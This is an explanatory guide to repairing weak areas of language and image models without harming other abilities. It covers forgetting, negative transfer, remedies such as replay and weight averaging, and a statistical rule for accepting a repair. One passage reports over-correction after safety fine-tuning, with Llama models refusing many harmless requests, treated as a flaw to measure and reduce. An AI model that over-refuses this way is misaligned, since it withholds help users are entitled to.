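Repairing a weak area may be especially likely to damage a model's other abilities. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that models forget most when the new data is very different from their pre-training data, as data for a weak area often is. *CapTrack* (2026) found that legal and medical training harmed robustness and default behaviour most, which a test of general knowledge would miss. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, and DPO caused much less.

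### When data for one group hurts another

In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave an early demonstration of negative transfer when they tried to repair a small model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Training it on examples made from templates for six weak topics lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. But its accuracy on PAWS, a set of pairs with similar wording but often different meanings, fell from 44.4% to 32.9%.

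This was probably because the data was too narrow. In another version of the repair, a person and GPT-3 searched for new failures after each round of training and added them to the data. This raised accuracy on PAWS to 53.8%, with about the same small loss on ordinary questions.

He and colleagues saw similar damage when they compared Targeted Data Generation with simpler repairs. Paraphrasing the examples in ten weak clusters lowered overall accuracy from 93.5% to 86.5%, and accuracy in one of those clusters fell from 76.2% to 26.2%. Group-robust reweighting left overall accuracy unchanged, but accuracy in another cluster fell from 53.8% to 30.8%. The reweighting result is much weaker evidence of damage, because its scores are consistent with a cluster of 13 questions and three fewer right answers. The paraphrasing scores suggest a cluster of 42 questions and 21 fewer right answers.

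New data sources can hurt a model even when they contain exactly the kind of data the test covers. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained image models to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added X-rays from a second. They measured accuracy separately for sick and healthy patients at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's data lowered accuracy on the worst-scoring group in 43% of 108 comparisons, and in 51% when they kept the total amount of data the same.

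The cause was usually a shortcut. If a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B, a model can score well by recognising which hospital an image comes from. It then does worse on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. This pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell. Giving both hospitals the same share of sick patients often helped, but not always. A language model could learn a similar shortcut if nearly all the new examples in one dialect were complaints.

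Increasing a group's share of the data doesn't guarantee better accuracy for that group. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) combined intensive-care records from 12 hospitals and found no reliable link between the change in an ethnic group's share and the change in its accuracy. At one hospital, adding records from any other source improved accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Each test set had only 400 patients, so the results for small groups are noisy. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports that worst-group accuracy fell from 75% to 50% at one hospital and gives small samples as the likely reason.

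### Over-correction

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) measured over-correction in two Llama models. They collected disguised harmful requests that the models sometimes obeyed, then trained each model on its own safe responses to the requests it failed most often. In a second version, they alternated these examples with *contrast cases*, harmless requests that look like attacks, paired with helpful answers. The table gives percentages on new requests.

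| Model and training | Harmful requests obeyed | Harmless lookalikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| 8 billion, failures only | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| 8 billion, with contrast cases | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| 3 billion, before | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| 3 billion, failures only | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| 3 billion, with contrast cases | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

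After training on failures, the smaller model refused more than half of plain harmless requests. A test using only harmful requests would have missed this problem and shown near-complete success. Control models trained on the same number of ordinary harmless requests refused only 4% to 5% of the plain harmless requests, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause.

Contrast cases removed more than half of the added refusals of plain requests but lowered safety by two or three points. Both models still refused more than three times as many plain requests as before. With contrast cases, training on a random half of the failures instead of the hardest half made the models less safe, but also less likely to refuse the lookalikes.

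According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), refusals spread because an update that makes a model more likely to refuse one harmful request has a similar effect on any request the model represents in a similar way, including harmless ones. Contrast cases therefore have to be close to the failures, like the boundary cases that Forge writes.

Over-correction also happens outside safety. After Ribeiro and Lundberg repaired a model that had rated neutral statements about immigration as negative, it wrongly rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral.

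### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it mainly prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Forgetting | More training, or fewer new examples |
| Smaller updates | Forgetting | More training steps, or a smaller gain in the weak area |
| Contrast cases | Over-correction | The work of writing them, and some of the gain |
| Averaging old and new weights | Forgetting | Some of the gain, and several versions to test |
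| A separate component | Harm outside the weak area | A system for directing requests, and harm wherever it makes mistakes |

*Replay* means mixing general data into later training so that the model keeps its earlier abilities. Riemer and colleagues compared it with a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour:

total loss = loss on the new data + β × divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. A larger β allows less change. The table gives averages over four model sizes and five tasks.

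| Training | Loss of general ability (points) | Gain on the new task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Equal number of replay examples | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.001) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Stronger penalty (β = 0.01) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Replay and weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and stronger penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay with a weak penalty removed about four fifths of the forgetting without reducing what the model learned. The stronger penalty removed the rest but reduced what the model learned by 40%. These results are averages over six benchmarks, so one ability could still have fallen sharply. Adding an equal number of replay examples doubles the training compute, while the penalty adds little compute when the developer uses LoRA.

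Replay should cover many abilities. Cho and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a new task and measured its average accuracy on four other tasks. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points with replay from one earlier task. With replay from four earlier tasks, none of which were in the test, it rose by 0.9 points. The gain on the new task was almost the same each time. If the total number of examples is fixed, however, replay leaves room for fewer new ones. In a smaller experiment, using replay for 59 of 256 examples reduced the worst loss from 1.6 to 0.9 points, but also reduced the gain from 1.2 to 1.0 points.

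Developers often don't have a model's original training data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 1B generate its own replay text by prompting it with only the marker that begins a document. With a divergence penalty on this text, the model learned a hardware design language with almost no forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on another model's pre-training data, but ordinary training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay.

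Riemer and colleagues found the opposite. Ordinary training on substitute web text helped, while text their models generated was too uniform to make much difference. A developer should therefore test any substitute in a short run. If the original data is public, the developer can use both kinds, as *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) did.

Replay can't help much if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on so much text that it could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English. Most of their models had under 50 million parameters, so it is unclear how soon large models reach this limit.

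A lower learning rate is the simplest way to make smaller updates, but halving it roughly doubles the steps needed to reach the same result. Training fewer parameters is not a reliable substitute, as the losses with LoRA show. In *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and change only the few neurons most involved in a failure. They report fewer side effects than with two other methods, but a developer would still have to test every group.

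Averaging the weights requires no further training. For each parameter, the developer calculates

averaged value = (1 − a) × old value + a × repaired value

and tests several values of a between 0 and 1. A lower a usually restores more of the old abilities and gives up more of the repair. Riemer and colleagues suggest combining this with replay but did not test it. The developer has to choose a on one set of questions and confirm the result on another.

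A separate component, such as a LoRA module used only for the weak area, leaves the original model unchanged for everything else. However, the *router*, the program that decides which requests go to the component, may send it the wrong ones. Suppose the weak area makes up 1% of requests, and the router sends the component 95% of these and 2% of all others. About two thirds of the component's requests then come from outside the weak area. If the component is 10 points less accurate than the original model on those requests, accuracy outside the weak area falls by only 0.2 points on average. But a router for Galician might send half of all Portuguese requests to the component, which would lower accuracy on Portuguese by 5 points.

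A developer who repairs a model several times can also restart from the same original model each time and train it on all the new data plus replay data, as *Programming with Data* (2026) describes. Each repair then takes a full round of fine-tuning, but damage from one round doesn't carry over to the next.

### An acceptance rule

A developer should decide what counts as an acceptable repair before training, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a particular loss doesn't matter. For a model with one weak group and 20 others, the rule might be:

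1. **Minimum gain.** The weak group gains at least 10 points on the confirmation set, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence range.
2. **Maximum loss.** No other group loses more than 3 points.
3. **Correction for many groups.** A fall counts as real only if luck would produce one that large less than 0.25% of the time. This is 5% divided by 20, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%.

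The list of groups should include the ones the repair is most likely to harm. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) describes an image model that often mistook lemons next to tea for consommé. The researchers trained it on such pictures and also tested it on real consommé, in case it had just learned to avoid that answer.

The repaired model should be compared with the model now in use. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that comparing each group's score with its best score from any earlier version exaggerates forgetting, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

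A repair can make a model worse on one group without lowering either average or worst-group accuracy. Suppose a repair raises the weak group, which supplies 2% of requests, from 60% to 75%, and lowers only one other group, which supplies 5%, from 82% to 76%. The average stays the same because the gain (0.02 × 15) and the loss (0.05 × 6) are both 0.3 points. If no other group is below 75%, worst-group accuracy rises by 15 points.

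Both models answer the same questions, so the standard error of a change depends on how many answers changed:

standard error = √((share newly wrong + share newly right − change²) / number of questions)

Suppose that in the weak group, 5% of 400 answers are newly wrong and 20% are newly right. The gain is 15 points, with a standard error of 2.4 points. The lower end of its 95% range is about 10.3 points, so the repair just meets the first condition.

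Suppose that in the other group, 12% of answers are newly wrong and 6% are newly right. Accuracy has then fallen by 6 points, and whether that fall is real or due to chance depends on the number of questions.

| Questions | Right answers, before and after | Largest fall expected from luck in 20 unchanged groups | Plausible true change | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41, 38 | 11 points | −23 to +11 | Unknown |
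| 200 | 164, 152 | 5.6 points | −14 to +2 | Unknown |
| 500 | 410, 380 | 3.5 points | −11 to −1 | Real, but perhaps within the limit |
| 2,000 | 1,640, 1,520 | 1.8 points | −8.6 to −3.4 | Real and over the limit |

With 200 questions in the group, the fall would count as real if the developer had planned to test only this group. But when the developer tests 20 groups of that size, the largest fall is usually about this big even if the repair hasn't affected the model's ability on any of them. With 2,000 questions in the group, the developer should reject the repair for the same fall.

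The developer should not treat an inconclusive result as a pass. If the rule rejected a repair only when a fall was proven, a group with 50 questions would have to lose about 17 points before the rule protected it, and the smallest groups would have the least protection. The developer should therefore collect more questions for any group whose score appears to have fallen by more than 3 points, and judge the group on the new questions alone. To save work, the developer can grade only the questions that the old and new models answer differently, because identical answers can't affect the difference in score. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes checking for damage by labelling 50 cases on which the old and new models disagreed.

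For groups where a loss would be dangerous, the developer can require proof that the loss is under 3 points. If every group has to pass at the 95% level, the results need no correction for the number of groups, because one damaged group is enough to block the repair. But requiring this proof takes far more data. If 18% of answers change in each group, the developer needs about 3,500 questions per group to give a harmless repair a 90% chance of passing in all 20 groups.

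Ribeiro and Lundberg instead counted a topic as broken if its error rate rose above 20% and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. A rise from 2% to 19% would not count under that rule, so it is safer to limit how much the error rate can rise.

These calculations account for chance in the choice of questions, which is enough for deciding whether to release one particular model. They don't show that the new data caused the fall, since a run with a different seed might avoid it. If scores for the same group fall in several runs, the developer can add replay examples from that group or contrast cases near its boundary with the weak area, then retrain. The next test needs new questions for both groups.
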